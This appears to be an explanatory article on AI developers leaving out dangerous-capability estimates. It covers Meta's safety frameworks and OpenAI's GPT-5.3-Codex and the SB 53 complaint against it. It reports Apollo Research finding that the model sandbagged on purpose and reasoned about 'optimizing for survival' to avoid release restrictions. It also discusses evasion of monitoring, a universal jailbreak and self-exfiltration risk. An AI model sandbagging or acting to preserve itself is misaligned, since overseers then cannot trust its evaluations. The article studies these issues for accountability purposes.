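# When AI developers may leave out an estimate of dangerous capabilities, and who should judge the reason

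## What a dangerous-capability estimate is, and the reasons given for leaving one out

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, test them for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Each of these four companies has published a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities it looks for, how it tests for them and which safeguards it requires once a model has them. When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, also called a model report, with the test results and safety measures. Readers expect the card to include a capability estimate, which is a stated judgement, in numbers or words, of how far the model has each dangerous capability. Some also look for a risk estimate, which is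 a judgement of how likely and how severe the resulting harm is.

A developer makes an impracticability claim when it leaves out the estimate and says that no method exists, or that the available one is invalid, too slow or too expensive. The claim may well be true, since the testing of AI models is a young science. But it is also convenient for a company that would rather not find out what its model can do, and outsiders often can't tell the two cases apart.

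### From a test to a published claim

A dangerous-capability estimate starts with a threat scenario, a description of how a particular kind of person could use a model to cause severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the industry body's member companies, gives the example of a novice who wants to make a biological weapon but lacks laboratory skills. The developer designs a test around that obstacle. Testing the harmful task itself would be dangerous and often illegal, so the developer uses a proxy test, which measures an easier or related skill, such as answering questions about failed virology experiments.

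The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a test of weapons knowledge even if it knows the answers. Testers therefore often use a version with fewer restrictions, give it tools and vary the instructions. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cite a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of software flaws of a common type. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper bound.

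The developer then compares the score with a capability threshold, a level set in advance at which extra safeguards are required. In its system card for the models o3 and o4-mini (2025), OpenAI reported that an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, had reviewed the results and determined that the models "do not reach the High threshold" in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. This determination is a capability estimate expressed in words. It rests on the committee's judgement of the scores and does not give a probability of harm.

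### Capability is not risk

Suppose a developer runs an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Four of 100 novices complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure without the model, and 12 of another 100 complete it with the model. The capability estimate is that the model triples a novice's chance of success. The developer needs more numbers to estimate risk. Suppose ten people a year attempt the real procedure, and one in a thousand of those who master it causes an outbreak. The yearly probability of an outbreak is then about 0.04% without the model and 0.12% with it. If the developer sells only to vetted laboratories and none of the ten people gets access, the capability estimate stays the same, but the risk drops back to 0.04%.

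A developer who refuses to guess at the "ten" and the "one in a thousand" can still publish the study, which gives a capability estimate without a risk estimate. Conversely, a company that has never tested a model's biology capabilities can defensibly call the risk of misuse very small if it runs the model only on one offline computer for three trusted employees.

Studies that have tried to convert a capability into a risk show the same gap between the two. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 biology and biosecurity experts estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, and at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The estimate for that same capability was 0.4% if the models had safeguards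 and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen orders. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI raised the share of science undergraduates able to make such a pathogen by ten percentage points, and also produced significant results in a study of attack planning, the yearly probability of an epidemic from a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

All of these figures rest on people's judgement, which has been wrong before. Most participants in the institute's survey expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to turn the results of even the most realistic tests into risk figures. A developer can therefore truthfully say that there is no agreed method for estimating risk, but it still owes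 an estimate of capability, because methods for that do exist.

### Five reasons for a missing estimate

Developers sometimes leave out an estimate because no test exists. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a critical risk in its safety framework. A safety researcher outside the company told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release, and that OpenAI could reasonably deal with it through its terms of service. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. The difficulty of measuring persuasion does not refute Etzioni's objection, because a model may have a capability that nobody can measure.

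A developer may also leave out an estimate because the existing test is saturated or invalid. A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. It is invalid when it measures something other than the capability of concern, and the Forum concedes that developers often give too little attention to validity. Saturation is an awkward reason to leave out an estimate, because the model has scored high on the test that people once relied on to rule out danger.

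A valid test may also take too long or cost too much. The Forum says that automated benchmarks take days, and that more detailed tests of specific skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Full simulations of an attack are so demanding that they may not be feasible for every model. Whether a test takes too long depends partly on the launch date, which the developer chose. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson suggested that such descriptions were not "very fair".

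The developer may have an estimate but keep it secret, for instance because it would help an attacker. It would then be false to claim that nobody could make one.

Finally, the developer may say that the model is not advanced enough to need an estimate. Models that a company expects to stay well below the frontier, the level of the most capable current models, "typically bypass" the assessment, and the Forum treats the early screening as sufficient evidence of lower risk. OpenAI gave this reason when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. According to Obsolete, OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", although its announcement advertised significant gains over its flagship GPT-4o in coding and in following instructions. This reason is itself a claim about capability, and OpenAI could have supported it publicly with a few days of benchmark comparisons against an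 older model.

Outsiders filled part of the gap. According to CyberScoop, the security firm SplxAI found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow misuse. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reports that on 14 May 2025 OpenAI opened a web page of ongoing safety results, which included GPT-4.1. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* lists measures of invented facts, harmful content and how easily the model's safeguards can be bypassed, but no estimate of how much the model could help with a weapon.

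OpenAI has since documented smaller releases too. For GPT-5.1, it published an addendum to an existing system card, and in late 2026 its *Deployment safety* page listed addenda for GPT-6.1 Terra and an October update of GPT-6 Luna. An addendum does not necessarily include a new capability estimate, though. In the one for GPT-5.1, OpenAI promises updated "baseline safety metrics".

### Omission and redaction

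Secrecy differs from the other four reasons because the developer has an estimate and removes it from the public document, which changes what a reader can ask for. This is a redaction, while leaving out an estimate that nobody made is an omission.

Readers of a redacted report can fairly expect to learn that something is missing, what kind of thing it is and why publishing it would do harm. An independent party can also read the withheld passage and publish an attestation, a statement confirming that it has seen the details and giving its conclusions. If the estimate is omitted because it was never produced, the independent party has no hidden figure to read and can check only the reason. The developer should instead explain what it tried, why the known methods failed, what other evidence it used and how it made the release decision without the estimate. A vague reference to "sensitive information"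 can blur the distinction between redaction and omission, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a number was withheld or never existed.

Whether the missing item is a biology test, a forecast of environmental damage or the likely cost of a lawsuit, three questions help to separate a sound reason from an excuse:

1. What justification did the developer, agency or company give, and what did the rules require of it?
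2. What counted as impracticable: a strict impossibility, or merely expense, delay and uncertainty?
3. Who assessed the claim, and could that person reject it?

### What silence means by default

When a model has no dangerous-capability estimate, whoever decides whether to release it still has to assume that it is either safe or dangerous. If they assume it is safe, a company that tests its model and finds a danger is worse off than one that never looked, so companies have a reason not to test. Assuming it is dangerous gives them a reason to test, but developers of small, harmless models then pay for tests or safeguards that nobody needs.

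*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a formula that shows how gaps in testing lead to underestimates. The paper puts danger on a single scale and uses the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. For a model that has passed a threshold, the probability that the tests reveal it is 1 − exp(−S), where S is the sensitivity of the tests summed over the range between the threshold and the model's true level. Testers detect the crossing 63% of the time if S is 1, but only 18% of the time if S is 0.2. With no tests in that range, S is zero and the estimate stays below the threshold however dangerous the model has become. The formula leaves out false alarms, so it only accounts for estimates that are too low. Real tests can also overstate danger, for example when researchers give the novices in an uplift study a clear goal and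 a working laboratory that a real attacker would have to find.

Developers and evaluators have options between the two defaults. A developer can classify a model as over a threshold as a precaution when tests cannot rule that out, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026. An evaluator can publish several figures when it cannot defend any single one, as the testing organisation METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

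### The assumptions under every test-based claim

A complete set of low scores does not settle the matter either. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list what must hold before such scores count as evidence of safety. For an existing model there are three main assumptions:

- The testers have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- Failure on the proxy test implies failure on the dangerous task. If the model can reach the same end by a route that does not need the tested skill, the low score is worthless as reassurance.
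- Elicitation has brought out the abilities that matter.

Dangerous-capability estimates are harder to defend when the harm comes from a model acting on its own than when it comes from human misuse. For misuse, testers need only find what attackers could find, and they can give themselves an advantage, such as a model without safety training. They have no similar human benchmark for a model that acts on its own, which may find methods that no person would think of or deliberately underperform in the test (sandbagging). Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify a claim that testers have fully elicited such a model's capabilities.

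Claims about future models need more support than claims about current ones. Developers look for precursor capabilities, milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they see them. This works only if the precursors do come first and the gap is long enough for a scheduled test to fall within it. The developer must also track everything that raises capability, including better data and algorithms, and accurately forecast the result. Barnett and Thiergart think the tracking may be feasible, but they find no method for predicting whether there will be a gap or how long it will be, and no track record for the forecasts.

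Later reviews found the same weaknesses in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 50% on this point because the framework acknowledged that its safety arguments needed many assumptions but did not say exactly what they were. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers argued against Google DeepMind's claim that its tests could adequately show the absence of certain stealth and situational-awareness abilities. They objected that the company had not ruled out sandbagging, that one set of tests was narrow, and that others were numerous but partly dependent on each other.

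Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions with a justification for each, except where publication would be unsafe, and have third-party experts judge the justifications. They say development should stop if the list is missing or the experts find it inadequate. Developers could not excuse a missing justification as impracticable, because an assumption that nobody can justify would count against them. Since Barnett and Thiergart hold that several of the assumptions cannot be justified at present, a regulator who applied the rule strictly would halt work on any high-risk model whose case for safety depended on tests of what it could do on its own. They would still have developers run the tests to learn about a model's capabilities, but would not let them use the results to argue that it is safe.

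## Meta's claim that reliable risk numbers were not yet possible

In February 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama and Muse models, claimed that reliable risk numbers were impracticable across a whole field, rather than for one test. In a footnote to its first safety framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) wrote that the science of evaluation was "not sufficiently robust as to provide definitive quantitative metrics for uplift". Uplift is the extra help that a model gives someone who attempts a harmful task. A second footnote said that current tests did not allow "a fixed set of quantitative metrics" for deciding when a model was good enough at the skills an attack requires. Elsewhere, Meta called quantifying risk an "imperfect science".

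The first footnote concerned the most important boundary in the framework, between "moderate" and "high" risk. Meta sorted models into three classes by how much they would help someone carry out a threat scenario. It could release a "moderate" model, which gave no significant uplift. It would not release a "high" model, which gave significant uplift, until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. If a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and no safeguard could prevent this, Meta classed it as "critical" and would stop development. Whether Meta could release a model therefore often depended on whether its uplift was "significant", a term for which Meta gave no figure.

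Meta relied on expert review instead. Its staff would first compare a new model with similar existing ones, then test an early version for abilities an attacker would need, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology. If the model did badly, they would keep training and monitoring it. If it did well, they would test it further, possibly with an uplift study. Experts would then discuss the evidence, with outsiders joining "where appropriate", and senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment of uplift. A leadership team would approve the release or ask for more tests or safeguards.

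Meta's claim is easy to accept as worded, because "definitive" is a very high standard. But an uplift study produces a number with a margin of error, and Anthropic has published such numbers from its own trials. Meta also listed uplift studies among its methods. It had no agreed threshold for significant uplift, though experts can settle that while the company publishes its measurements. The people who judged whether numbers were possible worked for Meta or advised it at its invitation, and no outsider could reject their answer.

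Others in the industry shared Meta's caution. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published four days after Meta's framework, gives the "nascent understanding of AI risk" as one reason setting thresholds is hard. Three months later, the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguished capability thresholds, which name a specific ability, from risk thresholds, which state an unacceptable level of risk in quantitative terms. Meta called its three classes risk thresholds, but they contain no probabilities or severity figures, so by the Forum's definitions they are closer to capability thresholds.

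Some developers did commit to numbers. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and the coding company Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most of their competitors. A score makes it easy to check whether a company has kept its promise, but the benchmark may measure the wrong thing.

### What Meta changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Meta replaced the document with a second version, renamed it the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and removed both footnotes. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as "more rigorous". The new version still calls evaluation a "nascent science" and risk quantification an imperfect one. Meta's appended log of main changes does not mention the deleted footnotes. The company has stopped making the claim in its old form but has not announced that it now thinks otherwise.

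It did add numbers, but they are cut-offs for test scores, not probabilities of harm. For cybersecurity, Meta gives the model simple hacking puzzles and counts a puzzle as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that solves fewer than 75% in every category stays in the lowest class, now called "moderate or lower". One that reaches 75% in any category counts as high-risk until Meta has tested it on harder and more realistic attacks. For biology, Meta gives an example of a standard for safeguards. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get around its safeguards. The main standard for a high-risk model is still verbal: it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome.

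Meta now classifies models more strictly for some risks it cannot measure, but leaves others outside its thresholds. A model can count as critical if it introduces new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot adequately describe or put limits on. In its advanced tests for loss of control, Meta treats a failure to rule out that a model can evade monitoring the same as evidence that it can. The dangers outside its thresholds include nuclear and radiological weapons and AI that controls drones or power grids, which Meta excludes because the methods for testing them are "too nascent". For nuclear weapons, Meta also argues that attackers lack materials more than expert information, which is a better reason and one that a weapons specialist could check.

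The stricter classes also have milder consequences than before. Meta changed its response to a critical model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and to a high-risk one from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". It now names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the people who assign the class, and either can approve deployment after reviewing the remaining risk. An internal team reviews the company's risk management, and the board oversees it. Responsibility is now clearer, but Meta still judges its own claim.

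Meta's reports on its Muse models show how the company describes risk under the new rules. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* calls the remaining risks "acceptable". In Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, a variant of the same model scores 95.4 for refusals on BioTIER, and the remaining risk is "moderate or lower". Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) states that the company "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, meets the high threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Meta released the model after concluding that safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". In October, Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reported a similar finding for chemical and biological misuse of a newer model.

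Meta reports refusal rates to a tenth of a percentage point but describes the remaining risk only as "moderate or lower." A category can be a legitimate estimate, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts qualitative estimates. But this category covers everything from almost no risk to just below high, so readers cannot tell whether one Muse model is safer than the next.

### Attempts to calculate the risk

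Researchers have tried to estimate the risks that Meta did not quantify. They usually start with a threat scenario and break it into steps, such as finding a target, getting into its network and stealing data. For each step, they estimate the probability of success with and without AI. They also estimate how many people try and how much damage a success causes. Where there are no records to count, they ask experts, often in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. A computer can then draw random values from the experts' ranges thousands of times to show how the uncertainties combine.

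In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, applied this approach to cyberattacks. They built nine models of different kinds of attack and asked experts to translate an AI system's scores on hacking benchmarks into changes in the number of attackers, their chances of success and the damage they do. The results suggested that AI would make attacks faster and more effective and extend them to more targets, though the source of the uplift varied by kind of attack. The method is weakest where it translates benchmark scores into real attacks, because that step still depends on judgement. The researchers also used language models as simulated experts, whose estimates need checking against reality as much as those of human experts.

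The numbers in the two biological studies described earlier also depend on judgement, but they are still useful for comparisons. A reader who distrusts the starting figure in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey can learn that the experts considered safeguards and the screening of DNA orders highly effective.

An invented example shows how quickly uncertainty builds up. Suppose that 10 groups a year attempt a certain attack. Without AI, each has a chance of success between 0.1% and 2%, and a new model multiplies that chance by between 1.2 and 3. The number of added successes per year is

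attempts × success rate without AI × (uplift − 1).

The lowest value is 10 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.002, or one extra successful attack in 500 years. The highest is 10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.4, or one every two and a half years. The highest value is 200 times the lowest.

| What the developer knows | Lowest added successes per year | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ranges above | 0.002 | 0.4 | 200 |
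| Uplift is exactly 2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Success rate without AI is exactly 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Only the ranges, but safeguards prevent 90% of added successes | 0.0002 | 0.04 | 200 |

Whether this range is useful depends on the limit set for acceptable risk. If society accepts up to 0.5 added successes a year, the model passes even on the worst assumptions, and if the limit is 0.001, it fails even on the best. If the limit is 0.05, the result depends on which assumptions are right, but the safeguards in the last row would bring the whole range below the limit if they work 90% of the time. However, there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable, as METR (2025) noted in its comparison of safety frameworks.

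Better information about the success rate without AI would narrow the range most. That rate is so uncertain that even after a perfect uplift study, the high estimate would still be 20 times the low one. This supports Meta's reluctance to put a number on overall risk. But the first footnote was about uplift, which is the part of the calculation that a developer can measure in an experiment.

There are two serious objections to publishing such a range. First, readers may remember only one number from it, or treat 0.002 and 0.4 as firm limits when they are guesses. Second, the model may leave out something important. The example keeps the number of attempts at 10, although an easier attack might tempt more people to try. If the number of attempts could be anywhere between 2 and 50, the range would run from 0.0004 to 2, a factor of 5,000. A developer can partly answer both objections by publishing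 the inputs along with the result. Readers could then replace an assumption they find implausible, which they cannot do with the word "moderate".

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when there had been too few severe reactor accidents to calculate how often they happen. For the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke possible accidents into chains of smaller failures, such as a stuck valve followed by an operator's mistake. They estimated the probability of each failure and combined these estimates to calculate the chance of a reactor core melting, which they put at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

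In 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but concluded that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced that it no longer considered the study's figure for overall risk reliable. But it kept the method and later used it widely to find which failures contribute most to the danger and which repairs are most urgent.

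The Lewis group's verdict on the overall risk figure resembles Meta's view of AI risk, but the nuclear regulator continued to calculate risks after receiving it. The comparison is limited because reactor engineers had records of how often pumps and valves failed and, unlike attackers, those parts do not adapt to defeat safety measures. Rasmussen's team also left out sabotage, the part of nuclear risk most like the misuse of AI. The precedent therefore supports estimating the separate steps of an attack and comparing safeguards more than it supports trusting a single total.

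### How developers' frameworks score on risk analysis

Meta was typical of the industry in giving few numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers, including Meta's first, against 65 weighted criteria. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. The median for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%. A company that matched the best practice in the industry on every criterion would still score only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, compared with 75% for risk governance.

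That low ceiling gives Meta's claim some support. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one developer commits to a measure, others have a harder time calling it impractical. Few such commitments exist for risk analysis. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that methods for analysing AI risk may still be under development.

The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from an earlier proposal that draws on practice in aviation and nuclear power. That proposal shares an author with their study, and they work or worked at SaferAI. They scored companies' written promises, which may differ from what the companies do, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement.

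Under their criteria, a developer first states its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then links a measure of danger to a measure of protection, so that a certain score on a hacking test, for example, requires safeguards of a certain strength. Finally, it uses a risk model to show that this pairing keeps the risk within the tolerance. The cut-offs that Meta introduced in 2026 provide some of what the second step needs, but they don't show why 80% safe answers on BioTIER would be enough and 70% would not.

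All 12 developers scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and the immaturity of testing is a poor excuse for that. A company does not need to measure anything to say that it would accept, for instance, at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills 1,000 people. A company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, even if it could reasonably argue that governments should set the limit because the public bears the risk. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a stated limit, outsiders have to infer that level from the safeguards the company chose.

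## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and the complaint under California law

Nobody outside Meta could overrule its claim that risk could not be quantified. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has given one outsider, the state's attorney general, a limited power to challenge what developers say about catastrophic risk. An early test of the law concerned whether OpenAI could treat a capability as absent from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex when it had no robust test for that capability.

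### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. According to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

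When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. The law prescribes no particular test or threshold, so a developer may omit an assessment that its framework never calls for, and can reduce what it must report by promising fewer tests. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the law doesn't require it to assess persuasion. A developer that dropped biological weapons would have a harder time, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with such weapons.

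SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must then describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. For example, a company could black out the name of a pathogen and explain that it did so for public safety. The law has no matching rule for omissions, and a developer that made no estimate does not have to say why.

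If the developer gives a reason, it must be honest. SB 53 forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The law makes an exception for a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that wrote "no test exists" while its staff were using one would not be acting in good faith, and even a sincere belief that none existed might be unreasonable if the company had never looked. The exception covers only statements, so it does not protect a large developer that breaks its own framework because it sincerely misread it.

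The penalty depends on the violation's severity and is capped at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue above which a developer counts as "large". Only the attorney general can sue to collect it, and must first find out about the violation, which a public summary may not reveal. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who assess critical safety risks if they report a violation, since they may be the only people who know that the company skipped a test.

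New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but will not take effect until 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. The governor's office put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish yearly reports. That office could ask a company about a missing estimate without first suing it, though developers would still decide first which capabilities to test.

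### The cybersecurity tests

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The company's framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company tested for this. Its staff studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced ways to exploit software, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to expand the attack or avoid discovery. They matched each skill with a benchmark:

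- In professional capture-the-flag puzzles, a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5.3-Codex did as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
- CVE-Bench measures how consistently a model finds and exploits real flaws in web applications. The new model scored 90% and its predecessor 87%.
- Cyber Range consists of simulated networks that the model must attack from start to finish. The new model solved 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor eight. A scenario counted as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded.

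OpenAI acknowledged that none of these tests was a realistic attack. The puzzles test isolated skills, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and Cyber Range lacks the defences of a hardened target and the clutter of a network in everyday use. OpenAI therefore called excellent results on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level.

If every High model must pass all three tests, a model that fails one is below High, but a model that passes all three may or may not be High. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.2-Codex as below High because it was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold, but would treat it as High because it could not rule that out.

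OpenAI had some evidence that the model fell short of its "High" level for cybersecurity. The security company Irregular tested a near-final version, which solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. OpenAI could have cited that result to avoid restrictions, but it accepted the risk of a false alarm instead. Chief executive Sam Altman went further than the system card and called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported.

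Because of the classification, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and required people who often used its riskier abilities to verify their identity. On a deliberately difficult test set, only 37% of the user prompts that the monitor flagged were ones it was meant to catch, so legitimate security workers could expect some interruptions. The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the safeguards that works across many harmful requests, in about ten hours. Classifying a model as a precaution means that safeguards are required, but someone still has to show that they work.

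### The evidence on long-range autonomy

OpenAI took a different approach to long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. This ability matters more in a model that is good at hacking. If such a model were also inclined to disobey, it might copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research. These risks exist inside the company even before any customer has access to the model.

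In the card, OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex had the long-range autonomy needed for this. It also wrote that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for the capability and had to rely on proxy tests, such as TerminalBench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks through a computer's command line. It gave neither a score nor a cut-off for TerminalBench in that passage. OpenAI also said that its monitoring of internal use suggested that the model had a low propensity for misalignment, meaning acting against its developers' intentions. That propensity is a separate matter from how long the model can work alone.

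Other parts of the card contain signs of the ability. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tested the model, saw it still producing new findings after tens of hours of analysis. These observations do not prove that the model could have run a secret operation inside OpenAI, because a long deception is harder to carry out than a long security analysis. But they make the lack of evidence less reassuring.

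The safety organisation Apollo Research also found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. It was also better at sabotage than earlier models, but only in short tasks where the testers had told it to commit sabotage. Apollo warned that such gains might weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's lack of capability. OpenAI had made such an argument about long-range autonomy.

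OpenAI ruled out a third capability, AI self-improvement. On two tests of research and engineering work, GPT-5.3-Codex performed close to or slightly below its predecessor, and OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached the level of a capable mid-career research engineer. The table compares the three decisions.

| Capability | Evidence OpenAI gave | What it said about its tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
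| Cybersecurity | Passed the thresholds on three benchmarks | Passing is necessary but not sufficient for High | Treated as High because OpenAI could not rule it out |
| AI self-improvement | Results close to or slightly below the predecessor's on two tests | The results allow OpenAI to rule out High | Below High |
| Long-range autonomy | Proxy tests such as TerminalBench | No robust tests or thresholds exist | Treated as absent because OpenAI had no evidence of it |

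Once the model crossed OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold, OpenAI treated the remaining doubt about its capabilities as a reason for precaution. OpenAI had no threshold for long-range autonomy that could trigger the same precaution, so the model got the benefit of the doubt.

OpenAI could reasonably answer that precaution needs a trigger, but it could have set a provisional one, such as a certain number of hours of useful unsupervised work, and replaced it when it had a better test. It said it was working on ways to measure the capability.

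### The Midas Project's complaint

In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, published in Fortune five days after the release, Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of not following its own framework. The framework required special safeguards against misalignment for models with High cyber capability. The Midas Project said OpenAI had classified the model as High but did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment. Failing to follow the framework would violate California's SB 53.

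OpenAI had written in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and could seem to require such safeguards for every internal deployment of a High cyber model. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations" and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The company said it was confident it complied with SB 53.

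The missing test therefore became decisive, because OpenAI read the framework as making the safeguards depend on a capability that it could not robustly measure. The Midas Project argued that the cyber classification alone was enough to require them. OpenAI would have struggled to show that it met this stricter requirement. It conceded in the card that its internal monitoring examined the model's activity only after the fact, and that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal deployment risks.

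The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not definitively prove its case even under its own reading of the rules, because an earlier, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he had read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

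OpenAI's interpretation makes sense as safety policy. A model that loses track of its work after an hour is unlikely to sustain a long campaign of sabotage, even if it hacks well. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI wrote the framework, chose the release date and announced the narrower reading on the day it benefited from it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. It does require a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This duty did not apply if OpenAI's note only explained the original meaning, but if the note changed the meaning, the old requirement was still in force when OpenAI deployed the model.

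Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, which it can change as needed, and to tell the truth about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that he was still building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

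### After the attack on Hugging Face

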